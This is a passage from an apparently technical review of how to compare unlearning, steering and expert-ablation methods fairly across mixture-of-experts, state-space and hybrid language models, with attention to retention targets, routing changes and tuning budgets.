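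Wang, Han and colleagues considered retuning each method to match retention, but rejected the idea. They found that small changes in training settings could have large effects, and that even intensive tuning often failed to reach the retention they wanted. Retuning also takes far more computation and a separate search for each method. These are good reasons to use mixing for the final adjustment, but the methods still need tuning.

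Researchers can instead use a checkpoint sweep, which avoids mixing. They save the model at several points during training and measure retention and forgetting at each. One run then gives a whole curve, and every point on it is a model the method produces. But the checkpoints may not fall near the target. In Llama 2 7B, GA's forget score quickly dropped to zero, so a sweep could miss the useful range. NPO's updates had become very small after about the first epoch, so its scores hardly changed and its later checkpoints would be nearly identical.

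Researchers can also sweep a training setting. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) varies the weight that training gives to retained examples and plots forgetting against several measures of utility. It warns that raising the learning rate easily lowers accuracy on the target material but often breaks the model.

The fairest procedure combines both approaches. For each method, researchers would save several checkpoints, mix each one's weights with the original model's until it meets the retention target, choose the mixture with the lowest forget score, and test it on new data. If a method does best with mixing but poorly at its own checkpoints near the target, its advantage may come from the linear interpolation between the weights. In mixture-of-experts models, mixing can also change which experts the router selects (see the next section).

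### Damage that the retained material misses

Like a capability budget, a retention target covers only the material that researchers test. In the first study, all the material was about invented authors, so two calibrated models could still differ in mathematics or science. Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the examples they retained may not represent a model's wider abilities.

Other work tests for damage more broadly. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) tests the model on 2,000 facts closely related to the removed ones, and tests general ability separately. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) adds MMLU, a measure of repetition and a comparison with the original model's answers. When the target is sycophancy, the related behaviour to protect is agreement with users who are right, because a model that learned to disagree with everyone could pass MMLU and still be useless as an assistant.

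The forget score can also be wrong. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained with GA that only repeated the word "always" and got perfect forgetting scores on three measures. A model trained with NPO also scored well, even though it correctly named the language an invented author writes in, because it had reworded the answer. Extraction strength may also miss reworded answers, since it requires an exact completion. Matching retention helps to expose a model that only repeats one word, but not one that rewords the answer.

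### One score or a retention target?

Despite the advantages of calibration, several later studies combine forgetting and retention in one score. Even Li and colleagues, one of whom led the work on unlearning with control, use a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. When 5% of TOFU is removed from Llama 3.2 1B, RMU and BS-T, one of their new methods, both score 0.55, but RMU's utility is 0.63 and BS-T's is 0.57, compared with 0.71 for the original model. If the largest acceptable utility loss were 0.10, only RMU would qualify.

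*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which compares ten methods for models that process both images and text, selects the checkpoint with the highest average of forgetting and utility for each method. It selects checkpoints on the same data it uses to report results, so the scores are probably too favorable. This kind of average also lets a method make up for lost utility by forgetting more, whereas a retention target limits how much utility it can lose. "Calibrated" can refer to such a target, but in *CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) it means that training penalizes unwanted tokens more when the model is more confident in them.

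### Retention targets for models with different baselines

A percentage target allows every model the same proportional loss only if the percentage is the same for all of them. Wang, Han and colleagues required Phi-1.5 to keep 95% of its original score of 0.443, and Llama 2 7B to keep 90% of its original 0.828. Phi could therefore lose 0.022 and Llama 0.083, almost four times as much. They conclude that unlearning is harder in smaller models, but Llama's larger allowance may explain part of the difference.

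Extraction strength can fall to zero, so a percentage of the original score is easy to interpret. Multiple-choice tests need the correction for chance from the previous section. With a₀ for the original accuracy and c for chance, the target accuracy is

c + τ(a₀ − c)

With four answer options, a target of 90% of raw accuracy would let a model that starts at 85% lose 14% of its above-chance score and one that starts at 45% lose 22.5%. Setting the target at 90% of the above-chance score lets both lose 10%.

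*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) sweeps one parameter instead of choosing a single target. It divides the resulting scores by those of the original model and calculates the area under the curve of forgetting against retention. Dividing by the original scores puts models with different baselines on the same scale, but the area can include settings that destroy most of a model's other knowledge. Calculating it only for retention above, say, 85% would limit the comparison to models that someone might use.

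## What changes in mixture-of-experts models?

Steering a mixture-of-experts model or editing its weights can change which experts process a token, and therefore which weights the model uses.

### How a steering vector changes the routing

The router scores each expert j by taking the dot product of the token's vector h with a vector of weights, w_j. If researchers add αv to the residual stream before the router, the score becomes

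r_j = w_j·h + α(w_j·v)

A softmax then turns the k highest scores into weights for the chosen experts' outputs. The added vector therefore changes each chosen expert's input and weight, and can change which experts are chosen.

The inputs and weights change gradually as α rises, but a replacement is sudden. Suppose the last chosen expert leads the next one by 0.3, and steering narrows the gap by 0.5 per unit of coefficient. At α = 0.5, the gap is 0.05 and the same experts still process the token. At α = 0.6 the gap closes, and above that the next expert takes over. The two experts have equal scores at that moment, so they also have the same weight, g, and the layer's output jumps by

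g × (output of the new expert − output of the old expert)

The last of the k chosen experts has the lowest weight, so g is at most 1/k when the weights add up to 1. A single replacement can therefore involve up to half of the routing weight in a model that chooses two experts per token, but at most an eighth in a model that chooses eight.

This example is simplified. Most routers read a normalized copy of the stream, so the gap doesn't shrink exactly in proportion to α. Each replacement also changes the input to later routers, which can cause more replacements. The gaps differ between tokens, so different tokens switch experts at different coefficients. A trait rate averaged over many prompts can therefore change smoothly even if single answers change abruptly.

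### What to record besides relative strength

Two interventions with the same relative strength (η) can change the routing by very different amounts, so a study should also report how many tokens change experts. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, measured the overlap between the experts chosen before (S) and after (S') an intervention:

overlap = |S ∩ S'| / |S ∪ S'|

With eight experts per token, replacing one gives an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78, and replacing four gives 4/12, or 0.33. Overlap counts all experts equally, although losing one with a weight of 0.4 matters more than losing one with a weight of 0.02. Half the sum of the absolute changes in weight, ½Σ|g_j' − g_j|, gives the share of routing weight that moved. Both versions of the model have to process the same text, or some of the difference will come from the text rather than the intervention.

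The load on each expert, the share of tokens it processes, shows whether the model has come to rely on a few experts. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added random noise to the router's scores in Qwen3 30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights that uses about 3 billion per token. More noise changed more of the chosen experts and generally made the load more even, so an even load does not prove that the routing is intact. Steering could make the load less even, because the same vector raises the same experts' scores at every token.

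### Does steering work better when the routing stays the same?

A router with 256 experts responds to at most 256 directions in the stream. If the stream has 2,048 entries, a random vector has on average an eighth of its squared length in those directions. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, removed the component in those directions from their steering vectors, which leaves the router's scores at that layer unchanged. For later layers, they first ran the model without steering, then corrected the steered activations so that selected routers computed the same scores as in the unsteered run.

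Zhang and colleagues' steering method, which protects the routing, raised average accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.0% to 58.6% across six mixture-of-experts models. RepE, an existing steering method without that protection, reached 42.2%. But Zhang and colleagues also computed the steering vector in a more elaborate way. With an ordinary difference of means and the same protection, accuracy was 46.5%, so most of the improvement over RepE came from the better vector. The remaining 4.3 points could come from the protected routing or from other differences between the methods.

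Zhang and colleagues applied four existing steering methods to Mixtral 8x7B. The average success rate was 9.5% when steering could change the routing and 51.8% when the model kept its original routing. This suggests that changes in routing can greatly weaken steering, though the comparison covers only one model.

But protecting the routing didn't prevent side effects. When Zhang and colleagues steered models toward a changed fact, the models preferred the new fact in 96.3% of cases, up from 16.8%. But they preferred the correct answer about a neighboring fact in only 22.9% of cases, down from 85.0%. With RepE, models preferred the new fact far less often (28.8%) but still preferred the correct neighboring answer in 68.8% of cases.

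### Five traits in a 35-billion-parameter model

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, ran strength sweeps on Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B. Each layer of this model uses 8 of 256 experts per token plus one shared expert, and three-quarters of the layers are recurrent (see the next section). The model worked on 50 tasks as an agent that could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. Yap steered five traits and describes three shapes of response:

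- For autonomy and deference, the effect rose with strength and then collapsed.
- For eagerness to use tools, medium strengths made the model worse, and a high strength produced a new behaviour, mostly web searches.
- For persistence and risk calibration, the model asked the user for help less often but did little else instead.

The evidence for the sudden change in tool use is weak. Yap tested only three multipliers, and the average number of tool calls, excluding requests for help, rose at each step, from 0.30 without steering to 0.72, 1.48 and 4.00. Only the share of tasks without any tool call rose and then fell (38%, 52%, 58% and 26%).

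At a multiplier of 3, the autonomy vector still worked, but the deference vector made the model stop calling tools. However, the vectors had different lengths, so the same multiplier produced a different intervention strength for each.

| Vector | Layer | Length of vector | Length added at a multiplier of 3 | Tasks without a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22 | 10.58 | 31.7 | 36% |
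| Tool use | 21 | 23.84 | 71.5 | 26% |
| Deference | 15 | 28.54 | 85.6 | 100% |

Yap argues that direction matters as well as strength, because the tool-use vector worked at 12.8 times the stream's root mean square (RMS) while the deference vector failed at 10.2 times. The second figure seems to be for a multiplier of 1. If it were for a multiplier of 3, the stream's RMS would be 8.4 at layer 15 and 5.6 at layer 21. However, Yap set the sparse autoencoders' learning rates in inverse proportion to activation size, and these rates imply that the stream is half as large at layer 15 as at layer 21. With a multiplier of 1, the RMS at layer 15 would be 2.8, which fits. At a multiplier of 3, the deference vector would then have failed at about 31 times the RMS, so its failure is not evidence that direction matters.

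A different pair of results supports Yap's conclusion better. At a multiplier of 5, the autonomy vector added a length of 52.9 at layer 22, and the model made no tool calls. The tool-use vector added a length of 71.5 one layer earlier, and the model still called tools in 74% of tasks.

Yap didn't measure which experts the model used and doesn't use routing to explain any of the three shapes. A sudden switch of experts could cause an abrupt response, but dense models can respond abruptly too, as GPT-2 did in Jeong's sweep. Repeating Yap's sweep with fixed routing would help distinguish expert switching from other causes.

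### Switching experts off

When researchers suppress a trait by switching off experts, the number of experts is a poor measure of the dose, because some process many more tokens than others. A better measure is the share of routing weight removed:

dose = average over tokens of Σ g_j

where the sum runs over the disabled experts and g_j is the weight each would have had in the unaltered model, or zero if the router didn't choose it. To combine several layers, average the dose over all the model's expert layers. Within one layer, disabling one expert with an average weight of 0.30 is a dose of 0.30, while disabling ten with 0.01 each is a dose of only 0.10.

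If every expert had the same load, disabling eight of a layer's 128 experts would remove 6% of its routing weight, and disabling eight of 64 would remove 12.5%. Real loads are uneven, especially within one topic. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *SEUF* that on text about a narrow subject, six to nine of the 64 experts in each layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite processed most of the tokens. Researchers should therefore measure the dose separately on prompts that elicit the trait and on unrelated prompts. Ideally, disabling the chosen experts would give a high dose on the trait prompts and a low dose on the unrelated ones.

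The effect of suppressing an expert also depends on what replaces it. Suppose the router selects four experts with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Setting the first expert's output to zero leaves a total weight of 0.6. Preventing the router from choosing that expert brings in another one, and in many models the weights then add up to 1 again. The dose is 0.4 in both cases, but the first intervention weakens the layer's output, while the second substitutes another expert's output for the missing one.

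Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) give evidence in *What MoE Routing Controls* that routing weight matters. In Qwen3 30B-A3B, they promoted the experts that most often process words about religion. When these experts had about 55% of the routing weight, religious words were 3.45 times as likely as in the unaltered model, but at 27% there was no clear effect. Promoting random experts did not raise the probability. In a test with clock times, the promoted experts already ranked first at every steered layer, yet raising their scores further increased the probability of a time from 0.139 to 0.457, an effect that a count of changed experts would have missed.

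The same increase in score can also have different effects in different models. Qwen3 rescales the weights of the chosen experts so that they add up to 1, but OLMoE doesn't. In OLMoE, Athmaram and colleagues' intervention raised the total weight from about 0.4 to 0.98, making the experts' combined contribution much larger than usual. Promoting the clock-time experts this way did not produce more digits, but when the team kept the total at its original level, the share of digits in the text rose from 0.04 to 0.28. Comparisons between models should therefore hold the total routing weight fixed.

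These experiments promoted experts, and the evidence on removing them is weaker. Athmaram and colleagues removed one expert at one layer, but this didn't reliably make religious words less likely than removing a comparable expert did. However, removing one expert in one of 48 layers is a very small intervention, so this result doesn't show what a larger one would do.

te Lintelo and colleagues used their mask, the set of amounts added to the router's scores, to stop four models from giving personal opinions on political questions. They scaled the mask to the standard deviation of each layer's scores, but still had to tune its strength separately for each model. They chose the most effective setting whose side effects stayed within 5%, much like a capability budget. On new questions, the share of answers that took no position rose from 31.8% to 75.4%, while the share of other questions that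 the models declined changed by at most 4.5 points. The gain ranged from 17.2 points in Mixtral 8x7B to 64.1 in Qwen3 30B-A3B. Mixtral has only eight experts per layer, which may make such a mask less precise, but the two models differ in many other ways.

In *THESIS-MoE*, Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026) searched three models for the expert blocks, single experts and attention heads that cause sycophancy, in which a model adopts a user's stated belief. Interventions that acted only where the trait was present removed 90% of this effect in the best case. These interventions changed what the components compute, so the result doesn't show that changing the routing would work as well.

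### Do weight edits disturb the routing?

Changing an expert's weights changes its output, which affects the input to later routers. Gu and colleagues edited 1,000 facts in Qwen3 30B-A3B and measured the overlap between the experts selected before and after editing in layers 11 to 40. After ordinary fine-tuning of layer 7 alone, the overlap was only 24–30%, meaning about four or five of the eight selected experts had changed. For unedited facts, the overlap was almost as low (25–31%).

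Their own method restricts each expert's weight change so that the expert's output on a set of reference prompts stays nearly the same. This kept the overlap at 87–90%, compared with 73–74% without the restriction. However, overlap doesn't reliably predict side effects. Two other methods had overlaps of roughly 40–55%, but one scored 71% on unrelated facts and the other 48%, compared with 84% for the original model.

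Unlearning can also change the routing. Zhuang and colleagues applied GA, one of the unlearning methods in the previous section, to two mixture-of-experts models. During training, the models selected steadily fewer of the experts they had originally used, even when the routers' weights were frozen. When the researchers trained only the experts, MMLU accuracy, which would be 25% with random guessing, fell from 60% to 32% in Qwen1.5-MoE and from 55% to 34% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

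Zhuang and colleagues suspect that training the model to forget sends tokens to other experts and damages those, leaving the knowledge in the experts that hold it. They therefore train only the most relevant experts and keep the router choosing them, which improved utility by up to 35%. If they are right, a model could have a low forget score and still contain the knowledge. Forcing the trained model to use its original experts and measuring the score again would test this.

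Expert switches also complicate mixing the original and trained weights. Suppose one expert's router score is 0.3 higher than another's in the original model and 0.2 lower after training. If the gap changes linearly, their ranking flips at λ = 0.6, and retention may change abruptly there. Searching for λ by repeatedly halving the interval can then miss the best value, so evaluators should test several values and record the routing at each.

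### What do shared experts change?

A shared expert processes every token, so steering can change its input but can't cause another expert to replace it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this protects part of the model's processing when the routing shifts, but this remains a hypothesis. They point out that RepE worked relatively well on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the only one of their six models with shared experts. However, its gain in changing facts was 23 points on DeepSeek and 25 on Phi-mini-MoE, which has no shared experts, and it gave DeepSeek no gain on TruthfulQA.

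Shared experts might also make it harder to steer through the router. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why promoting experts for religion had no effect in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. However, the same intervention worked in Qwen1.5-MoE, which also has shared experts.

Shared experts clearly change the strength of an intervention. If a shared expert supplies half of a layer's expert output, removing half of the routing weight removes only about a quarter of the total. Studies that compare models with and without shared experts should also report how much of the layer's whole output the intervention removed.

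### Should a dense comparison model match total or active parameters?

Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B stores 35 billion weights (parameters) but uses about 3 billion per token. A dense model with 3 billion weights does a similar amount of computation per token, and one with 35 billion has a similar capacity to store knowledge, but either may differ from the Qwen model in its abilities. Zhuang and colleagues note that Qwen1.5-MoE performs about as well as dense models with 7 billion weights while using only a third as many weights per token.

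For steering vectors, the width of the residual stream may matter more than the total or active parameter count, because width affects how unusual an activation a given η produces. The residual stream in Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 2,048 entries, half as many as in Llama 3.1 8B. For methods that edit weights, the total parameter count is more relevant because it includes all the experts that training could change.

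None of the studies in this section tests whether the active or total parameter count better predicts how a model responds to suppression. Zhuang and colleagues found that unlearning did more damage to their two mixture-of-experts models than to Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, but they didn't match the models by size or training. The safest design compares a mixture-of-experts model with two dense models from the same family, one close to its active parameter count and one close to its total. If the mixture-of-experts model's result falls between theirs, size alone could explain it. If it falls well outside that range, the architecture is a more likely cause, though training differences could also explain it.

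## What changes in state-space and hybrid models?

In a state-space model, an intervention at one token changes a memory that later tokens inherit, so its strength also depends on which tokens it alters and how many. With single numbers in place of the matrices, a layer updates its state by

s_t = a·s_(t−1) + b·x_t

where x_t is the layer's input at token t and the decay a, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old state that survives each step.

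### How long a push lasts

If an intervention adds 1 to the state at a single token, a^k of that addition remains after k more tokens. If it adds 1 at every token, the total approaches 1 + a + a² + … = 1/(1 − a).

| Decay a | Single push, 20 tokens later | Push at each of 20 tokens | Push at every token, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost nothing | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 12% | 8.8 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 18.2 | 100 |

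Ordinary inputs build up too, but they partly cancel if they vary from token to token. If they average zero and are unrelated to each other, the state is typically 1/√(1 − a²) times as large as one input's contribution, or 2.3 times at a = 0.9. A constant push therefore grows relative to the rest of the state by a factor of

√((1 + a)/(1 − a))

A push's relative strength grows by a factor of 4.4 at a = 0.9 and 14 at a = 0.99. A push with a relative strength of 0.1 at the layer's input would reach 0.44 in the first state and 1.4 in the second. The real growth is probably smaller because neighboring words are related.

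Unlike a state-space model, a transformer stores a key and a value for each token, which later tokens use to find and read it. If steering alters them, they stay altered, so a token 2,000 positions later can read the change as well as one 20 positions later. The changes also add up differently, because an attention head's output is a weighted average of the values, with weights that sum to 1. Shifting every value by p therefore shifts the output by p, regardless of the number of tokens.

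Some recurrent models also average. The original RWKV layer, whose equations appear in *In-Context Language Learning* (2024), divides a decaying sum of weighted values by a decaying sum of the weights. Adding p to every value therefore adds p to the result, however slow the decay. So the tenfold build-up at a = 0.9 occurs in the state, but not always in the recurrent layer's output.

The original RWKV learns a fixed decay for each entry of its state, but in Mamba the decay depends on the current input. If 19 tokens have a decay of 0.9 and one has a decay of 0.1, only 1.4% of a push survives all 20. In RWKV-7, as *DREAMSTATE* (2026) explains, each token can also erase part of the state along a particular direction, so two pushes of equal size may last for different lengths of time. Steering can also change the decay, because the model computes it from the steered input. The best way to find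 out how long a push lasts is to process the same text with and without the push and measure the difference between the states after, for example, 1, 5, 20 and 100 tokens.

The strength of the intervention therefore also depends on how many tokens are altered and where they are. With a = 0.9, steering a long prompt but not the answer leaves an accumulated push of 10 at the end of the prompt, which decays to 1.2 after 20 tokens of the answer. Steering only the answer gives a push of 1 at its first token and 8.8 at its twentieth. A multiple-choice test that scores only the first token of the answer would make prompt steering look much stronger, while a test with long written answers could favor answer steering.

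### Steering the residual stream or the state

Researchers can add a vector to the residual stream, where it affects the states of later layers, or directly to a layer's state. The relative strength of a state intervention is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of that layer's state. This measure isn't interchangeable with relative strength in the residual stream, because the two vectors belong to different spaces. A change to the state also reaches the output only through the readout C_t, which varies from token to token, so a large change may have no effect until a later token's C_t reads out that part of the state.

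Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, edited both in three generations of Mamba and in Nemotron 3.5, a hybrid of Mamba-2, attention and mixture-of-experts layers. They warn that the raw lengths of the two kinds of edit are not comparable doses. In one test, the model had to name a member of a category, such as a country. If it would have answered "Canada", they tried to change the answer to "Brazil" with

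h' = h + |h·u|(w − u)

where u and w are the directions for the old and new words, both of length 1. They used the same formula for the state. They edited every prompt token in the middle half of the model's blocks and counted a success if the new word was among the five most likely next tokens.

| Model | Residual stream only | State only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 93.5% | 65.0% | 95.5% |
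| Mamba-2 2.7B | 86.9% | 77.0% | 99.4% |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | 97.9% | 90.9% | 93.0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 97.4% | 78.7% | 100% |

Editing the recurrent state alone is enough to change the answer. The higher rates for the residual stream don't show that it is the better place to intervene, because the formula sets each edit's size from the activation and doesn't match edit sizes across the two locations. In Nemotron, the residual edits also covered 27 blocks and the state edits only 12, since the other blocks in that range have no recurrent state.

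Very small state edits can have an effect when they cover many tokens and blocks. In Mamba-2, Wang and Reid limited each edit to a relative size of about 0.026%. The new word rose in the ranking in 332 of 335 trials, but reached the top five in only 49. Random edits never moved it into the top five. The edits persisted in the state and covered 33 blocks, so the total intervention was much larger than the size of a single edit suggests.

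Adding a residual-stream edit can make a successful state edit fail. In a harder test, where the model had to use the new word to answer a question, editing only Mamba-3's state gave the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials. Editing the residual stream, with or without the state, never did. In one question about an animal's nose, changing "elephant" to "snake" in the state alone produced the correct new answer, "tongue", but editing both made the model output "snake". The combination used both edits at full strength, so it may have been too strong.

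The recurrent state can also hold information that has disappeared from the residual stream, which matters for suppression. Wang and Reid asked Mamba-2 about the U.S. state where the Space Needle stands. They could read "Seattle" from the recurrent state at block 28 from the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt, but for part of that span they couldn't find it in the residual stream at any block. Removing a trait's direction from the stream at such tokens could leave information about the trait in the recurrent state.

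But information that researchers can read from the state may not affect the model's answer. Wang and Reid removed up to ten readable directions at each token in each edited block of Mamba-2. Removing them from the residual stream changed 15 of 37 correct answers, while removing them from the state changed none.

When measuring relative strength in the residual stream of these models, researchers should check whether one entry dominates the stream's length. In the middle blocks, the largest entry accounts for about 85% of the stream's squared length in Mamba-2 and 94% in Mamba-3, but only about 20% in Mamba-1 and Nemotron. An added vector with η = 0.1 is therefore 0.26 times as long as the rest of the stream in Mamba-2, 0.41 times in Mamba-3 and 0.11 times in Mamba-1. Removing the large entry changed every correct answer in Mamba-2 and Mamba-3, so researchers can't ignore it and should report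 η calculated with and without it.

A fair comparison would tune each kind of intervention, and the two combined, to the same off-target KL or capability loss.

### An early comparison with transformers

Paulo and colleagues compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM 3B, a transformer pretrained on the same text. They also compared RWKV-v5 7B with Llama 2 7B Chat. They fine-tuned every model except Llama on the same conversations. They then applied CAA, usually with multipliers between −3 and 3, to the seven behaviours that Raj later studied.

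Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most about 0.15 in Mamba (for survival instinct) and 0.20 in BTLM (for hallucination). Sycophancy hardly changed in either model. Among the larger models, steering changed sycophancy and refusal less in RWKV than in Llama 2, but the changes in RWKV were more regular.

These results could mean that recurrent models are harder to steer, but too much differed between the interventions to establish this. Paulo and colleagues didn't rescale the vectors, reasoning that vectors of equal length have different effects when models' activations differ in size. But leaving the vectors unscaled doesn't match their strength relative to the activations either.

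They also added the vectors at all token positions, so the dose in Mamba and RWKV depended on how quickly the states decayed. For each multiplier, they reported the layer with the largest effect. This can favor models with more layers, and one curve may combine results from several layers. They didn't match capability loss, so one model might have tolerated much stronger steering than another. The largest effects in Mamba and BTLM were for different behaviours, and a difference of 0.05 between two maxima is weak evidence.

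Another problem with comparing RWKV to Llama 2 is that the two models were trained differently. Mamba and BTLM are a better pair. The study shows that CAA can change the behaviour of recurrent models, but its results can't be used to rank the architectures by how easy they are to steer.

Paulo and colleagues also computed steering vectors for the state. Steering the state and the residual stream together usually had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but a smaller one than the sum of the two effects. For survival instinct in Mamba, the combination worked slightly less well. The researchers suggest that steering the residual stream already changes the state, so steering the state as well adds little. The same pattern would appear if the effect levels off as steering gets stronger, even if the two interventions worked separately. One way to investigate would be to compare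 both interventions together at half strength with either one alone at full strength.

In a writing test, adding a state vector for French to RWKV just once, right before the answer and with a multiplier of 0.5, made the model write a whole story in French. The vector's effect on the state may have decayed slowly, or the model may have continued in French because its first words were French. Adding the vector and then measuring the state on a fixed text would distinguish between these explanations.

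### Multiplying activations in Mamba

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiplied activations instead of adding to them. They looked for a layer that limits the flow of information through Mamba 130M and chose layer 20 of 24, at a relative depth of 0.87. From the 768 parts of that layer's activations, they selected those that vary strongly with Δ, the step size that controls how much each new input changes the state. They multiplied 435 of these by 5 and another 155 by 2.

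Multiplying an activation by 5 adds four times its original length, so the intervention's relative strength is 4. The multiplication acts inside one block, not on the whole residual stream, so this figure isn't comparable with the relative strengths in earlier sections. The intervention is closer to changing a component's factor m from 1 to 5.

Mohan and colleagues chose the factors on a general text collection and report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. For Mamba 130M, they report an average of 23.32% and a largest improvement of 17.5%, on the instruction-following test IFEval. An average can't exceed the largest value, so the two Mamba figures can't be on the same scale.

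A separate test of layer choice also conflicts with the reported gain on IFEval. Accuracy was 72.5% both without steering and with steering at layer 20. Steering at layer 18, 19, 21 or 22 lowered it to between 59% and 69%. The test used the strength tuned for layer 20 at every layer, so the other layers might have done better with smaller factors.

The study also removed activations that seemed to store facts. Perplexity on nine kinds of fact rose by 46–475% in Mamba, but in a transformer the changes ranged from −45% to +22%. These results would show that Mamba is more fragile only if the two interventions were equally strong, and a transformer has no Δ for choosing an equivalent set of activations. The steering experiments aimed to improve task performance, so they also don't show that multiplication can suppress a trait.

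### Counting depth in hybrid models

Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention. Some alternate the two, while others run both in parallel inside each layer. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) and *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) each study one model of each kind. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) covers several more, including Nemotron-H.

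| Model | How its layers are arranged |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 18 recurrent and 6 attention layers, in sequence |
| Zamba2 1.2B | 37 recurrent and 6 attention layers, in sequence |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 24 recurrent, 4 attention and 24 feed-forward layers, in sequence |
| Falcon-H1 0.5B | 36 layers, each with both kinds in parallel |
| Hymba 1.5B | 32 layers, each with both kinds in parallel |

The table's layer counts follow different conventions. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) uses the usual one, in which a layer is an attention or recurrent part followed by a feed-forward part. In Nemotron-H, each feed-forward part counts as a separate layer, so its 52 layers would be about 28 under the usual convention.

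Counting only attention and recurrent layers hardly changes relative depth if the parts alternate regularly. The last attention layer in Nemotron-H has index 40 and a relative depth of 40/51, or 0.78. If we count only attention and recurrent layers, five recurrent layers follow it, so its index is 22 and its relative depth is 22/27, or 0.81. The difference is a bigger problem for numbers of layers, because a search over nine neighboring layers covers nine attention or recurrent layers in Qwen3.5 but only about five in Nemotron-H.

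Interventions at many layers have the same problem. The middle half of Mamba-1 2.8B contains 33 blocks, while the middle half of Pythia 2.8B, a transformer of the same width and similar size, contains 17. Adding a vector with the same relative strength at every block in that range would add it almost twice as many times in Mamba.

For interventions on the residual stream, researchers should count every layer that adds to the stream and use the same convention for all models. For interventions on the state, they can use only the recurrent layers, but should still report each layer's depth in the whole model. Weight edits need another check because some models reuse a block. According to the survey *Speed Always Wins* (2025), the original Zamba reuses a single attention block among its Mamba layers. Changing that block's weights therefore intervenes at several depths.

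### Before or after the last attention layer

Two neighboring layers of a hybrid model can respond very differently if one comes before the last attention layer and the other after it. Kale and colleagues tested this with short stories, such as one in which a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden. To say where the ball is, the model first has to identify Alice as the relevant person. They copied the residual stream at the last token from one story into another in which Alice was somewhere else.

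In Nemotron-H, copying the stream just before layer 40 made the model favor Alice's location in the new story. Copying it just after layer 40 instead made the model favor the answer from the original story, although the two points differ by only 0.02 in relative depth. The four attention layers accounted for 95% of the shift toward the original story's answer, even though the model also has 24 recurrent layers.

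*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that recurrent layers in hybrid models help build the query that attention uses to search earlier tokens, so they can influence what attention retrieves. An intervention in a recurrent layer may therefore act mainly through a later attention layer, and have a much weaker effect if no attention layer follows. Studies of hybrids should report the intervention's relative depth and how many attention layers follow the intervened layer.

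In a hybrid, the effects of an edit can also persist in two ways. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) explains that in Qwen3.5, attention layers store information about every token, while recurrent layers keep a fixed-size state and a short history of recent inputs. Changing the residual stream early in the prompt can affect all three, but editing only the recurrent state leaves the information stored by attention in place. This affects some results in earlier sections. The Qwen3.5 models that Cao and colleagues steered are hybrids, so their comparison with Llama and Gemma also compared two types of architecture.

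Some hybrids can also retrieve facts from the recurrent layers that follow their last attention layer. Kale and colleagues took a story in which Alice was in the garden and replaced the states of those layers with states from a story in which she was in the kitchen. In Nemotron-H, this multiplied the odds of "kitchen" over "garden" by 2.7, while swapping two locations that didn't affect the answer changed the odds by a factor of only 1.06. The model still usually answered "garden", because attention had already strongly favored that answer. When the team removed the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, the new states increased the share of stories in which "kitchen" ranked first by 22 percentage points.

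This worked in four of the seven hybrids they tested. It did not work in Nemotron-H 47B or Nemotron Nano 12B v2, although both have the same type of recurrent layer as Nemotron-H 8B. It did work in Nemotron Nano 9B v2, although NVIDIA made that model by shrinking the 12B one. Even closely related hybrids can therefore need separate searches for where to intervene in the state.

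## How should tuning effort, controls and statistics be handled?

If even closely related models can need separate searches, the result of a comparison depends partly on how thoroughly researchers search. Testing a method at 100 settings instead of five makes it more likely that its best setting is included, and also gives the method more chances to score well by luck. Every method therefore needs the same search budget in every model.

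### What counts as an equal search?

The simplest tuning budget is the number of settings tested, which *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) defines as the number of layer–coefficient pairs that a search evaluates. Some concepts in the study responded well over a broad range of pairs, while others had a narrow peak that a coarse search could miss. A guided search, which uses earlier results to decide what to test next, found high-performing settings more reliably than a fixed grid with the same number of evaluations. Giving every method the same number of evaluations is therefore fair only if every method also gets the same kind of search.

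A budget can also limit compute. Suppose it takes a minute to test one setting of a steering vector and an hour to fine-tune and test a model. Five hours then allow 300 steering settings but only five fine-tuning runs. Giving each method 20 settings instead would take 20 minutes for steering and 20 hours for fine-tuning. An equal number of settings is better for finding out what each method can do, but someone choosing a method with limited resources will learn more from a comparison at equal compute.

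A third option is to give each method the same number of labelled examples. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, has a training set of 144 examples for each concept, half of which show the concept. The methods still used different amounts of this data, because full fine-tuning needs only the 72 examples that show the concept. SAEs learn their features from unlabelled text. Labelled examples used to choose settings should also count toward the budget.

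Testing every method at the same strengths can favor the method they were chosen for. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) compares a new method with several older ones, including CAA and ODESteer. It uses the ODESteer paper's range of strengths for each model, from 3–4 in Mistral 7B to 20–23 in Falcon 7B, and adds a strength of 1. As a result, it tests no strength between 1 and 13 in Qwen2.5 7B. CAA often improved as the strength rose, so its best setting may lie above the range chosen for ODESteer.

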